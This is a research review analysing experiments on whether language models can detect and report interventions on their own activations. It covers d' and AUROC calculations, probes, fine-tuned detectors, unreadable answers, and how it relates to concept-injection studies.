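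The second measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counted as half. In the same example, the altered run gets a "yes" and the sham a "no" with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. The two answers agree with probability $0.03 + 0.63 = 0.66$. The AUROC is therefore $0.27 + 0.66/2 = 0.60$. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC always equals $0.5 + (H - F)/2$.

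The two measures can disagree sharply when a model almost always gives the same answer:

| Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.600 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 51% | 50% | 0.03 | 0.505 |
| 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.505 |

The last two rows have the same one-percentage-point difference and the same AUROC, but $d'$ is about 30 times as large in the last row. When a rate is near 0% or 100%, a few answers can change $d'$ considerably.

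### Near-chance answers in 11,216 pairs

The largest test applied several doses at layer 16 of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 32 items from each benchmark. It produced 11,216 complete pairs, with a pooled $d'$ of 0.0039 and an AUROC of 0.5007. The models reported a change 0.14 percentage points more often in altered runs, a difference of about 16 reports in total.

A test that finds no significant effect may simply be too small to find one. Ferrara therefore used an equivalence test, which gives an upper limit on the effect that the data allow:

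$$\delta = (\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5) + z_{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{SE}$$

Here SE is the standard error and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of error. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, so the limit is about $0.07 + 1.645 \times 0.02 = 0.10$ points above chance. Ferrara reports that the data exclude an advantage of 0.11 points at the 5% level and one of 0.15 points with p < 0.0001.

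Both models perform at chance, but they favor opposite answers. In a smaller comparison of all eight models, Qwen answered "no" in every scorable altered and sham run, while Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of shams. Testing more pairs makes the estimate more precise, but it can't reveal a weak internal signal if the model's answer hardly ever changes. The logits of "yes" and "no" might reveal one, as they did in the concept-injection experiments.

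The comparison of all eight models had only two items per benchmark and 508 complete pairs. It gave a pooled $d'$ of 0.0000, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.043. Estimates for individual models ranged from −0.431 to 0.531, but they were based on few pairs. Mistral's estimate fell from 0.538 to 0.370 when six more pairs were added, and it was 0.022 in the large test.

### Whether there was anything to report

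A model can't report an alteration that leaves no trace in its activations. Ferrara's linear probes found a trace in both models of the large test. After training on 144 activation vectors, the probes were right in 46 of 48 cases for Qwen (95.8%) and 36 of 48 for Mistral (75.0%) at layer 16. Ferrara also retrained the probes 200 times with shuffled labels, and none did as well as the real ones.

The probes made no errors at layers 20 and 24 in either model, or at layer 31 in Mistral. Ferrara concludes that the information is still available where the model forms its report. However, each probe reads an average over all prompt positions, including the altered ones, while the model answers from the last position. A trace could therefore be easy to find in the average without having reached the last position. A probe at the last token, such as the one Rubin and colleagues used in OLMo 3, would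 test this directly.

### Models trained to report a perturbation

The procedure might also miss a correct report. To rule this out, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered runs and 400 shams. In the altered runs, a hook replaced the residual state at layer 16 with a random direction at the first three token positions. The fine-tuned model then reported the change in 100 of 100 trials with new directions and raised no false alarms in 100 shams.

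Its $d'$ of 5.15 is the highest possible score for 100 trials of each kind, because the correction changes rates of 100% and 0% to 99.5% and 0.5%. The true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The result shows that the questions and scoring work for this strong alteration. It doesn't show whether weakening a head or suppressing a feature leaves a trace that a model could learn to report.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) set the precedent for such training in *Steering Awareness*. They trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report concept vectors added at the last prompt token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%, up from 8.1% before training. No model falsely reported an injection in the clean runs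 of this test.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to answer that there was no injection after a random vector was added, and their Gemma model then gave that answer for 94% of such vectors. Ferrara's model, by contrast, learned to report random replacements. Each model learned to detect what its trainers had labelled as a change, so a high score doesn't establish that it can detect perturbations in general.

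The detector also proved specific when tested with directions from other extraction methods. The Gemma model detected at least 64% of injections when the new direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the one used in training, but at most 9% when the similarity was below 0.3. Fonseca Rivera and Africa interpret this as evidence that the model is not a general anomaly detector, although their training had discouraged it from becoming one.

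Training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. In five models, vectors that push towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports training models on a different task, picking out an altered sentence. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters got better at this, and the training hardly affected their benchmark scores.

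A trained model can also report a state correctly without reading it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report a neuron's activation, an attention weight or whether an SAE feature was active. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the natural values well. But when the researchers overwrote a value in a late layer, the report usually didn't change to match unless the value was at the last token. The models had learned to infer the value from other information that normally accompanies it.

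Tang and colleagues then overwrote values at random during training and taught the models to report the new ones. This removed most of the problem without making reports of natural values worse. The ability carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers absent from training. Tang and colleagues recommend testing both natural and overwritten values, because a model that succeeds only on overwritten ones may be detecting anomalies. Ferrara tested a fine-tuned model only on imposed changes, which checks the procedure but doesn't show that the model can report its ordinary states.

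### A signal in Qwen's confidence

In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" in all 94 scorable altered runs and all 96 scorable shams, but its stated confidence averaged 0.620 in altered runs and 0.858 in shams. Using confidence to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

Ferrara first interpreted this number as evidence that the model knew when its own reports were right, but later corrected this. Since Qwen always answers "no", its answer is right in every sham run and wrong in every altered run. Predicting whether the answer is correct is therefore the same task as predicting whether the run was altered.

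The confidence signal shows that an alteration can affect what a model says about its state without changing its yes-or-no answer. The model may not have recognised the alteration, though, because a strong disturbance might lower its confidence on any question. Ferrara compares confidence only between altered and sham runs. Confidence ratings after the impact-matched random perturbation, and on unrelated questions, would help to distinguish recognition from a general loss of confidence. The analysis also doesn't correct for selecting Qwen, which gave the clearest result of the eight models, although the result remained when Ferrara changed how unparseable answers were scored.

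### Results for heads and features

Only the third test included heads and features. It consisted of 19,520 measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection question produced 1,113 complete pairs. Subtracting the pairs for heads and features leaves 709 for the residual stream.

| Object | Pairs | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 709 | Several layers | Interval includes zero |
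| Attention heads | 212 | Four heads in layers 8 to 24 | Interval includes zero |
| SAE features | 192 | Layers 9, 20 and 31 | $d' = 0.232$, AUROC 0.5026 |
| All | 1,113 | – | $d' = 0.022$, AUROC 0.5036 |

The value of 0.232 for SAE features is the largest for any object, yet the AUROC is almost exactly at chance. A single answer can account for both numbers. Suppose the model said "yes" once in the 192 altered runs and never in the shams. The hit rate is then $1/192$, and the correction replaces the false-alarm rate of zero with $1/384$:

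$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(1/192) - \Phi^{-1}(1/384) = -2.56 + 2.79 = 0.23$$

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{192} = 0.5026$$

Ferrara traces the effect mainly to one feature at layer 20, with a $d'$ of 0.264 over 64 pairs. A single "yes" in 64 altered runs gives the same value. Gemma's apparently high $d'$ of 0.531 in the eight-model comparison likewise comes from two "yes" answers in 88 altered runs and none in the shams. The AUROC is the better guide in all these cases, as Ferrara also concludes.

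The feature results can't show whether SAE features are harder to report than other objects. *Gemma Scope*, the source of the features, covers only Gemma 2 models, so every feature pair must come from Gemma-2-9B. If Gemma gives nearly the same answer whatever happens, it will score near chance for any object. Object and depth are also confounded, since the layer-20 result depends on the same feature. A fair comparison would need residual and head alterations in Gemma at layers 9, 20 and 31.

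The sensitivity checks didn't cover attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features either. Ferrara reports probe accuracies and a trained reporter only for the residual stream, with the alteration at layer 16. Under the study's rules, a near-chance report is uninformative if a probe finds no trace of the alteration, but there are no probe results for the heads or features.

A perturbation may leave no trace. If a suppressed feature was already inactive on a prompt, the pair compares two identical runs. For heads, self-repair can hide the effect on the output, and weakening a head that does little on a given question may have almost no noticeable effect. Four heads are also a very small sample, since Qwen2.5-7B alone has 784 query heads.

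### Answers that the software can't read

The models had to answer in JSON, a structured text format, usually within 128 tokens, and many of their answers were unreadable. In the eight-model comparison, the share of unreadable answers ranged from 0–2% for Qwen2.5-7B to over 80% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 29% and 53%, depending on the condition.

The main analysis drops a pair if either answer is unreadable. In the third test, 14.4% of answers were unreadable in altered runs and 11.1% in sham runs. Because these rates differed, the alteration influenced which pairs remained as well as how many.

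Such losses can hide a real ability. For example, 30 correct reports in 100 altered runs and 10 false alarms in 100 shams give $d' = 0.76$. If the alteration garbles 15 of the 30 correct reports and nothing else, the hit rate among the remaining runs is $15/85$, or 17.6%, and $d'$ falls to 0.35. If it garbles only runs in which the model would have said "no", $d'$ rises.

Ferrara therefore repeated the analysis with unreadable answers counted as no evidence of a change:

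| Test | Unreadable pairs dropped | Unreadable answers counted as no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, 11,216 complete pairs | 0.0039 | −0.122 |
| Three models, 1,113 complete pairs | 0.022 | −0.061 |

The values are negative because altered runs produce more unreadable answers, which are scored as zero, not because the models recognise alterations and deny them. This scoring rule can also create a false success. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score rose from 0 to 0.83 because its answers were unreadable at different rates in the two conditions.

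Neither scoring method gives evidence of detection, but the choice between them affects the result far more than sampling error does. At a "yes" rate of about 30%, roughly the average of the two models in the large test, a $d'$ of −0.122 corresponds to an AUROC about two percentage points below chance. The equivalence limit of 0.15 points therefore applies only to pairs in which both answers were readable.

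Unreadable answers also explain most of the inconsistency in the study's model count. Ferrara excluded Qwen3-14B because only 5 of its 384 answers were usable, and reports results for eight models, but some passages and headings still refer to nine. The stated 216 evaluations match nine models, each tested on twelve benchmarks with two hook durations. At 16 measurements per evaluation, that would make 3,456 measurements, but the stated total is 3,072, which matches eight models. The inconsistency doesn't change the detection scores because the excluded model formed no complete pair.

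Qwen3-14B failed because it begins with a chain of reasoning, which used up the 128 tokens before it reached an answer. When Fornasiere and colleagues started the reply for the model and read only its next token, it located noisy sentences perfectly.

### How far the negative result reaches

Ferrara's result is compatible with the positive findings from concept injection, because the experiments differ. Lindsey added a vector with a known meaning and chose the layer and strength that worked best. OWMI's alterations mostly removed or weakened something and involved no concept that the model could name. In the eight-model comparison, all alterations were at layer 16, which is two-thirds of the way through the smallest Qwen model but a third of the way through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Rubin and colleagues point out that weak reporting at one site doesn't establish a general inability to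 report alterations.

The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the site, as it did in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' injection experiments. OWMI uses a fixed set of questions, so it can't distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that would use it if prompted differently.

The random-direction controls also complicate the claim that the models can't detect alterations. Seven of the eight models answered "yes" more often after a random perturbation than after the chosen alteration. GLM-4-9B answered "yes" 38.0% of the time after random perturbations, 6.7% after the chosen alterations and 4.5% in shams. Comparing its random-perturbation and sham rates gives a $d'$ of about 1.4 and an AUROC of 0.67.

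Ferrara counts this against the models because their reports respond to disturbance in general, not to the particular object under test. This is the right standard for a claim that a model can identify the object. But the detection question is only whether the computation changed, and after a random perturbation the correct answer is also "yes". GLM's answers therefore carry some information about one kind of change. However, the rates come from unpaired runs, and the perturbation may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so control questions are needed before the result can count as detection.

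Fornasiere and colleagues did use such controls in a yes-or-no version of their test with noise and dropout. Without a perturbation, none of their eight models answered "yes" in more than 12.6% of trials. At the strongest noise that left simple comprehension intact, most answered "yes" in at least 95.9%. A model with exactly these two rates would have a $d'$ of 2.9. Their control questions ruled out a general push towards "yes".

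Their results show that some open-weight models can report that something disturbed their activations. But those models were mostly larger than Ferrara's, and adding noise to a whole sentence at every layer is a much broader change than altering one site. Ferrara's strongest evidence covers a narrower case. With these questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B gave almost the same yes-or-no answers whether or not a hook had altered the residual stream at layer 16.
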